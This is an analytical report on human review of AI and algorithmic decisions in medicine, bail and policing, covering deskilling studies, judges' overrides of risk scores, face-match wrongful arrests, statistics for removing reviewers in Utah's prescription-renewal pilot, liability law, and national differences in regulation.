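A doctor who relies on software for years might gradually lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

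A six-point drop would matter because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian study, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for the patients' characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI.

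The two studies measured slightly different things, and both included few doctors. Still, a fall as large as the one in Poland lies just outside the margin of error for experienced doctors in Norway. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but not an established one. Neither study covered years of AI use, which would worry a hospital most, or doctors who had trained with AI from the start and had no earlier skill to lose.

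### Judges who override risk scores

The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. In a random half of bail hearings, the court official acting as judge saw the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other half, the researchers calculated the recommendation but kept it from the court.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The EU court's test in the SCHUFA case requires courts to distinguish relying on a score from merely agreeing with it, and few courts have the data to do so.

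Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe whether a person held on cash bail would have committed a crime if released without it. But the two groups of cases differed only in whether the judge saw the score, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference in errors between them and set limits on how well the score would have done alone. They found that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge. Human review was worth having in Dane County, although the judge did not reliably pick the right recommendations to reject.

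An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the court saw the score. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with scores were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the PSA predicted poorly in the county and that bail itself deterred very few people, in which case even a perfect reviewer could have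 achieved little.

Most judges in another American city did worse than their algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study of bail decisions there between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. About 90% of the judges did worse, and on average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, adds that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

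This does not necessarily contradict the Wisconsin result. That study, in Dane County, compared the judge's decisions with the official recommendations, which included strict cut-offs. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does, even if the cut-offs applied to it are so strict that the system recommends detaining too many people.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm said they considered facts it didn't, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The other judges seemed to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

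Overrides were also uneven in Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that age, employment and marital status were linked to more lenient departures, while black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendation implied. Longer sentences linked to race are much harder to defend than leniency towards the young, which may be deliberate, since youth makes reoffending more likely but can also make an offender less blameworthy.

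Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that judges rely too heavily on scores. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk assessment in a large Texas county cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months. The economist Alex Albright found a stronger response to lenient recommendations, which increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation lets judges share the blame if someone they release commits a crime.

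Human review looked better at an American child-abuse hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff may have had an advantage over a bail judge with little information about the defendant, because they could compare the score with what the caller told them.

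### Arrests after a face match

Face recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database and lists people who look similar. Many American police forces tell officers to treat a match as a lead to investigate, which makes the software advisory.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he hadn't committed and held him for about 30 hours. The facial recognition report that linked him to the stolen watches carried a warning that it was "an investigative lead only" and did not justify an arrest. Before the arrest, detectives also showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video of the theft but had not seen it in person.

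The photo line-up added little independent evidence because the software had found someone who resembled the thief, and a person comparing the same faces was likely to make the same mistake. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. The EU's requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match has a similar weakness if both only compare faces. A location record or a receipt from another town would be a better check.

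In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied only on a face recognition match, even though the department's policy did not allow a match to establish identity. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from paying damages. The allegations remain unproven, and a trial could still clear the detective.

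In a similar lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A Florida man is also suing several agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

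We can't calculate an error rate from these cases because we don't know how many searches were run or how many wrong matches officers caught. The known victims are also the ones who could prove their innocence. Someone wrongly matched who was at home alone on the day of the crime might have pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

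People and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong. The combination also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text or an image.

The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most research on doctors who use chatbots. Later trials largely fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a later trial by some of the same researchers,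 doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model.

In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested having AI give either the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat AI alone.

These trials gave the AI an advantage, because somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them down. If an AI system had to work from a confused patient's own account, a doctor might add much more. The Dane County judge, who had access to the arguments at the hearing and other facts that the PSA does not use, also did better than the score alone.

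### Can a weak safeguard make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Many of them allow an algorithm to influence serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then reassures the public without making the algorithm much safer, and helps governments adopt tools they would otherwise find hard to defend.

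The Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use because judges would have discretion and receive written warnings.

Green also warns that oversight shifts blame from the officials who chose the system, and the company that built it, to the reviewer who failed to correct it. The Kentucky lawsuit partly supports this worry, because the police department can point to a policy that banned relying on a match alone, while the detective may have to pay damages. But the detective may have ignored a clear and sensible rule, and would then deserve the blame. Albright's bail study suggests that blame can also shift away from the reviewer, when judges use a recommendation to protect themselves. Both shifts make it harder to hold anyone fully responsible.

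Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before it starts using the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove the reviewers.

The argument is weakest in its general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The hotline staff noticed wrong scores, and the dermatologists mostly resisted CORA when its sources didn't support it. People also make many mistakes without any algorithm, so rejecting a flawed tool doesn't guarantee better decisions. Green's critics can reply that review fails mainly because organisations design it badly, which researchers have begun to test.

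### Which improvements have researchers tested?

**A blind first opinion** requires the reviewer to record an answer before seeing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first, in an online experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who only received an explanation with it, but they liked the designs less. The effect on professionals seems limited, since CORA's dermatologists and the pathologists all answered first and some still abandoned correct answers. The recorded answers do let a hospital find out how often the software changes a doctor's mind for the worse. But answering first removes most of the time savings, because the doctor has to do the whole task.

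*Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. When they did switch, their estimates were less accurate under time pressure. Extra time might therefore make errors smaller but not less frequent, which would be useful for a percentage estimate but would matter less for a yes-or-no decision such as bail.

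Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. None of the court or medical trials above tested requiring reviewers to write down why they accept an output.

Explanations from the AI do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise.

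**Warnings about doubtful outputs** have the best recent evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

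The trial doesn't show which of the two warnings helped. It may also have been an easy test, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. If all the models had learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light might have been green for a wrong answer.

Airport security already uses **planted test cases**. Software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that staff check, then tells them whether they noticed. A hospital could mix reports with known errors into a radiologist's queue, and keep any that the radiologist approved from reaching patients. Errors would then be less rare, which should help reviewers catch them if they behave like the volunteers searching luggage. The hospital would also learn how many errors each reviewer catches, and could include difficult but correct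 reports to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the system.

The medical experiments show that planted errors can measure how well doctors catch mistakes, but they don't show that planting errors routinely improves review. Doing so could also make doctors distrust good advice. Courts could test judges by asking them to decide closed cases in which some of the scores have been changed, since a court can't present a fictional defendant to a judge as real.

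## What would justify removing the human reviewer?

A hospital or court can justify removing the reviewer if it has good evidence that the system does no more harm alone than with the reviewer, and if someone will compensate the people it harms. For routine decisions, such as renewing a blood pressure prescription, a large enough trial could supply that evidence, though Utah's trial is still far too small. Detention is much harder to test, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released.

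### Safer than what?

The evidence a system needs depends on what it is compared with. If one serious error were enough to rule a system out, the same standard would rule out every doctor. The average professional is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't fit a patient who can't get an appointment, whose alternative to the software may be no medicine.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) used this last comparison in its May memo on Doctronic. It pointed out that telehealth companies already renew prescriptions, usually without access to the patient's earlier records, and that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cited an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But some of those people forgot their pills, couldn't afford them or disliked the side effects, so easier renewals could prevent only some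 of these deaths.

Whether the software reduces harm depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious harm affects 2 in 1,000 patients who renew through software, 1 in 1,000 who renew through a doctor, and 10 in 1,000 who go without the drug. The software then doubles the harm to people who would have renewed through a doctor, but cuts it by four-fifths for people who would have gone without. It reduces harm overall if more than one user in nine would have gone without. Utah doesn't know that share, and according to the memo, the people who choose the service may not be typical patients.

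The best way to decide whether to remove a reviewer is to compare the software alone with the same software plus the reviewer. Utah's patients already get renewals through the software, with a doctor approving each one. The deaths from missed medication are therefore a reason to offer the service, but they are a reason to remove the doctor only if waiting or paying for approval makes patients give up on renewing.

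### What a clean trial proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The software may still make serious errors that, by chance, didn't occur in those cases. If it makes one in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate.

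| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Utah's original agreement with Doctronic set the first phase at 250 patients and the first two phases together at 1,250. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make 1,200 serious errors. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 requests in its first nine months, so even a record with no errors would not rule out an error rate of 1 in 200.

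If a trial finds one serious error, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. Rejecting software outright for any serious error would also exclude some good systems. A system that makes one such error in 10,000 cases would fail a 3,000-case trial about a quarter of the time.

These bounds assume that the reviewers recognise every error. If they notice 40% of errors, 250 clean cases show only that the true error rate is below 3%. The bounds also assume that future cases resemble the trial. Utah now requires 250 renewals in each drug class, which is sensible because clean renewals of statins are poor evidence about blood thinners. But small groups within a class remain almost untested. If 25 of the 250 patients have kidney disease, the error rate among them could be as high as 11%.

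A trial with ordinary patients also doesn't show what happens when someone tries to trick the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says outside testers who tried this found potential vulnerabilities, but it still judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

### What sampled review misses

Doctronic's co-founder told Fortune that doctors would check a random 10% of renewals once the first phase ended. If 10,000 renewals contained 10 serious errors, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A 5% sample, the smallest Utah's agreement allows, would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Doctors would have to review about 26% of renewals for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

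Sampling works better over a longer period. If the error rate stays the same, 30,000 renewals contain 30 errors, and a 10% sample has only a 4% chance of missing them all. Doctors will probably notice a persistent problem eventually, but by then the errors will have reached many patients.

Doctors could find more errors with the same number of reviews if they concentrated on the riskiest renewals and checked a small random sample of the rest. The proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement also has a language model check every conversation. That avoids relying on a sample, but the checking model may make the same mistakes as the software it checks.

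A blood test can reveal harm that the patient did not report to the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed requiring a recent blood test around the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts.

### Why detention is harder to test

A doctor can examine a patient after a prescription renewal to find out whether it was a mistake, but a court that jails someone before trial can't find out whether that person would have missed a hearing if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Software that jailed everyone would appear to make no mistakes, because nobody would have the chance to miss a hearing.

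In the invented example below, a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrested 80 of them. The software would also release 800 people, but not all the same ones.

| Defendants | Number | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the judge, and the software agrees | 700 | 50 |
| Released by the judge, but the software would jail them | 100 | 30 |
| Jailed by the judge, but the software would release them | 100 | Unknown |
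| Jailed by the judge, and the software agrees | 100 | Unknown |

The software's choices would lead to between 50 and 150 rearrests. The total would be lower than the judge's 80 only if police would have rearrested fewer than 30 of the 100 people in the third row. A researcher could estimate that number from released people with similar scores. But the judge may have jailed these 100 for reasons the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court.

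One partial remedy is to compare lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants if a court assigns cases at random. Researchers take the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have the software choose which of them to jail until its release rate matches the strict judge's. If the people still released miss court less often than those the strict judge released, the software chose better than the strict judge.

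In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used such comparisons to support a simulation with New York City data. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. This is good evidence that many judges choose badly, but it comes from a simulation rather than a court that used the algorithm. Comparing judges also provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

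A court could also release a random share of the borderline defendants it would otherwise have jailed, and record what happens. This is easier to defend than jailing people at random, although a victim of someone released this way might disagree. Kentucky could do something similar by extending its release protocol to defendants with slightly higher scores.

A court can gather evidence for letting software release people without a judge, because each release gives it another outcome to check. Detaining someone prevents the court from seeing what that person would have done if released, so it can't gather the same evidence for letting software detain people.

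### When the software or the people change

A trial tests one version of the software, but Doctronic proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and update its guidelines regularly. Under the agreement as signed, the patient count doesn't restart when the software changes. Doctors could therefore stop reviewing every renewal just as the company introduced a version that few of the first 1,250 patients had used. The company could also change the error rate by tuning the existing model to approve more renewals.

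Reviewing 3,000 new cases after every update would be expensive. A cheaper method is to run stored cases through the new version and have doctors examine only those where the answer changes. This works well for X-rays, because the image stays the same, but less well for interviews, because the new version may ask a question that the old one never asked. Utah could also copy the FDA, which lets device makers seek advance approval for planned changes and the tests each change must pass.

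Accuracy can also decline even when the software stays the same, because the people it assesses change. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer will miss them, and a score based on older records will overstate the risk. In Utah, the first people to try an AI service may be younger and healthier than those who join later.

Regulators should therefore decide in advance when to bring reviewers back. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no error rate at which doctors would resume approving every renewal. A sensible rule would have doctors approve every renewal in a drug class again after any serious error in the sample, or after an unexplained jump in the share of requests the software approves.

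Restoring human review also requires enough reviewers. A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month but employs only enough doctors to check 1,000 would have to pause most renewals. The affected patients would then need another way to get their medicine, and emergency refills from pharmacists would help only for a while.

### Who pays when no clinician decided?

Suppose the software renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. No doctor sees the request, and the patient ends up on dialysis.

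In the United States, the patient would normally sue for malpractice and try to show that the doctor's care fell below a competent professional's. But the doctor named on this prescription never saw the case. Stanford's Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the AI company takes on the doctor's responsibility. Courts haven't settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

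Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and told Fortune that the policy holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. But insurers generally pay only what their customers legally owe. Doctronic tried to limit what it could owe in its terms of service, by denying that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed that neither term should apply to renewals in the trial, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

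The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, but it doesn't specifically require insurance. Utah could add that requirement, since this coverage is becoming available. An executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company says in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that some insurers now offer special policies or add-ons for practices that rely heavily on AI.

A harmed patient would probably get no compensation from the state. Utah law generally shields the state from damages claims over licences and approvals, and the agreement requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the two agencies that signed it. The officials who decide when doctors may stop reviewing renewals therefore bear few of the consequences if they decide too early.

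An EU patient would have an easier claim, against the software's maker. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also called the revised Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability to software, so the patient only has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Software is defective if it lacks the safety the public can reasonably expect or the law requires.

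The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove a defect. A court must presume one if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption. Neither a contract nor national law may cap the compensation, so a $200 limit would have no effect.

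The maker owes the patient just as much when a human reviewer was careless. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates or continued learning while it controls the software. If an update changes the software substantially, the updated version legally counts as a new product.

The directive still leaves gaps. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It also doesn't make every wrong answer a defect. If software errs once in 10,000 cases and doctors err once in 1,000, a court might decide the software is as safe as the public can expect. A patient harmed by one of its errors could then receive nothing from the maker.

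The directive covers death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to property or data, but not loss of liberty. Someone jailed for a month because of a faulty score would have to prove a medically recognised injury or rely on other national laws.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that makers and users of AI were at fault, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

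England's health service is a more reliable source of compensation for patients. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, confirms that its schemes cover care involving AI. It advises hospitals to make manufacturers hold enough indemnity cover and to agree with them how the hospital would recover its costs. It also warns that product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear, as harm from a missed cancer might. But patients must generally still prove negligence, which could be difficult if the hospital had tested the software properly and no clinician was involved.

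### The cost of keeping the reviewer

Keeping a human reviewer isn't always the safe choice, because a reviewer who adds more errors than they correct harms people. In the previous section's example, the system made 10 errors per 1,000 cases on its own and 26 with review. If all these errors are equally serious, requiring a person to approve every case means that 16 more people per 1,000 suffer one.

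Waiting for a human reviewer can also keep people in jail longer. Kentucky released 26,250 people without a judge's review in about a year. If each had waited six more hours for a judge, they would together have spent about 18 more years in jail. In medicine, reviews often take up doctors' time. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that renewal requests by email add unpaid work to prescribers' already heavy administrative load. At two minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours that doctors could spend with patients.

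Stanford HAI, a university research institute, suggested in 2024 that failing to adopt new tools could eventually count as a harmful decision. If software clearly outperformed its human reviewers, a hospital might have to justify keeping them. For now, the public is more likely to hear about a death caused by software than one caused by a doctor who wrongly overruled it, so officials have a reason to keep the reviewer even when more people die as a result.

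The main objection to removing the reviewer is the loss of accountability. An injured patient may want an explanation from someone who can apologise or lose a licence, and a low error rate doesn't provide that. But Brookings, a think tank, argues that makers have less reason to improve a medical robot if the doctor takes all the blame when it fails. Doctors could in theory press makers for better products, but Brookings doubts that this works in a market with few suppliers.

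The accountability argument is strong when the reviewer weighs the case. But a doctor who approved a renewal after three seconds can explain little beyond what is in the software's log. For routine prescriptions, it would be better to make a named medical director responsible for the decision to stop reviewing, and to require the company to carry enough insurance to pay for its errors. Patients could then question the director and sue the company.

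A medical-style director who answers for the system as a whole would not be enough for a defendant facing jail. If people have a right to be judged by another person, such a director can't satisfy it, however low the system's error rate.

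## Why do countries set the limit in different places?

Who made the rules, and what abuse they had in mind, explains more of the differences than staff shortages or public opinion. Some differences are unintended, because officials apply older laws on doctors or radiation that were written without such software in mind. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, reviewed its members' policies in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) and found that only 3% of them, or about one country, had developed national legislation on AI in health.

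A handful of cases can't prove any of these explanations, but they can count against one.

### Shortages create demand for AI, not permission

Shortages of care probably don't explain why some governments set looser limits on AI. Utah defends its pilots as a way to reach people who can't get care. Most of its counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. But India has far fewer doctors per person than Utah, and its limits are no looser.

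China's hospitals are crowded too. In *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance*, Zhao (2026) lists a growing shortage of skilled staff in radiology and pathology among the reasons to use AI. Yet Zhao, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, wants people to keep the final decision, as China's rules on diagnosis and prescribing require.

India's courts are even harder to explain this way. The law minister told parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). In the high courts, 80,660 cases had waited more than 30 years. By November the total had reached 58 million, and more than 7,300 posts in the district judiciary were vacant, according to Mohanty's *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (2026). The Supreme Court's draft rules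 would still bar AI from deciding any of these cases.

The backlog may be a weaker argument for AI judges than it seems from its size. The minister blamed it on complicated facts, the nature of the evidence and poor cooperation from lawyers, investigators and witnesses, and a faster judge would fix none of these. India could also reduce the backlog by filling the vacant posts.

Shortages seem to influence which tasks governments want AI to help with. Utah's second pilot covers psychiatric medicines because the state lacks psychiatric care. But a shortage doesn't determine whether a person must approve the result. China and India have responded to shortages in ways that keep doctors involved. China gives village doctors software that advises them, and India lets doctors see patients by video.

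### What abuse was the rule meant to stop?

The instant prescriptions that some online pharmacies issued help explain China's ban on AI prescribing. Buyers also got around the checks by reusing old prescription codes. Software that approved prescriptions would have made this abuse easier. The online drug market passed 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026). Regulators had a reason to keep it open, since Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) describes it as an important channel for patients who want branded and innovative medicines.

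However, the United States had a similar problem and chose a narrower rule. In 2001 Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died after taking a painkiller he had bought online with a prescription from a doctor he had never met. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring an in-person examination before online prescribing, but only for controlled substances. Utah's pilots exclude those drugs. Past abuse can therefore explain why a country is wary, but not how many medicines its rule covers.

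India's draft rules followed cases in which AI-invented judgments appeared in court orders. In one, the Supreme Court found that three of the cited judgments did not exist, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026). These cases are a good reason to make judges and lawyers check citations, but they have little to do with bail scores. The proposed ban on scores responds more to the American dispute over COMPAS, so a country's rules can also reflect abuses in other countries.

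France had a similar rule long before modern AI. In the 1970s, a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number caused a public outcry. A 1978 law then barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as the basis for any ruling that assesses their conduct.

### Who writes the rule?

In Utah, an office created to test new technology wrote the terms for AI prescribing. Its director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that most practitioners see the lines between medical jobs as "kind of sacred". He said his department, the Department of Commerce, "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

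The doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, but they learned of the Doctronic pilot only once it was live. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme. Several medical professionals did review the pilot before launch and suggested many safeguards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But they were only advisers, and the people with the power to sign worked for agencies whose job includes removing barriers. If the waiver had needed the board's approval, the pilot would probably not have started in January.

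A licensing board can protect its members' trade as well as patients. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a North Carolina dental board, controlled by practising dentists, was not immune from antitrust law when it tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Self-interest is a weaker explanation in Utah, because many doctors regard prescription renewals as unpaid paperwork.

Judges have a similar conflict of interest when they regulate their own courts. India's draft would let software translate and do research while judges keep the decisions, which is what one would expect from judges protecting their role. But Kentucky's Supreme Court did the opposite when it let court staff release some defendants without calling a judge. (Those judges gave up routine calls about low-risk people and kept the difficult cases, so it may not have felt like much of a loss.)

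Where a country sets the limit depends on the rule-maker's legal powers as well as its motives. India's Supreme Court can bind the courts through its own regulations, but its draft regulations don't cover the police. In the United States, states license doctors and the federal government regulates devices, so Utah had rules of its own that it could waive. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

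### Rights on paper and control in practice

Constitutional rights only partly explain the differences. The American and Indian constitutions both require the state to follow legal procedure before taking away a person's liberty, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed risk scores with warnings, while India's Supreme Court has proposed an absolute ban.

Rights have more effect where courts can strike down laws that violate them. In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analyses of stored data to prevent crimes. The court found that the provisions allowed this with too little justification, but it did not ban the technique. Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation, so they could not limit the police in this way.

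The political use of courts may explain why China uses judicial software heavily but firmly requires that judges decide cases. Software that warns of unusual sentences can help senior officials supervise judges, while judges still take the blame for bad rulings. *Judicial Systems in the Age of Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, an undergraduate research article by Theos, quotes scholars who warn that technology can become "a means to curb judicial autonomy". Theos adds that anyone with a substantial say in building or regulating such software gains influence over rulings. That would include an American company that sells software to a county court.

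Political control is one possible explanation for China's approach. Another, more innocent one is that governments want similar crimes to get similar sentences, an aim England pursues with published guidelines. Xinjiang, where police alerts helped to fill detention camps, is stronger evidence of political control.

### Does public opinion explain the limits?

Public opinion doesn't explain why Utah lets AI automate prescriptions and China doesn't. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index* reported in 2025, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

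Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, also found Americans unusually worried. Half were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Yet South Korea has passed a comprehensive AI law, while the US Congress has not. In the same survey, 89% of Indians and 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI well.

These surveys asked about AI in general. Someone who is enthusiastic about translation apps may still want a doctor to choose their medicine, so opinion could matter more than the figures suggest. Online surveys in China also tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average. The officials who wrote these rules mostly didn't have to ask the public. India's judges and China's drug regulators don't face elections, and Utah's agreement didn't need a vote.

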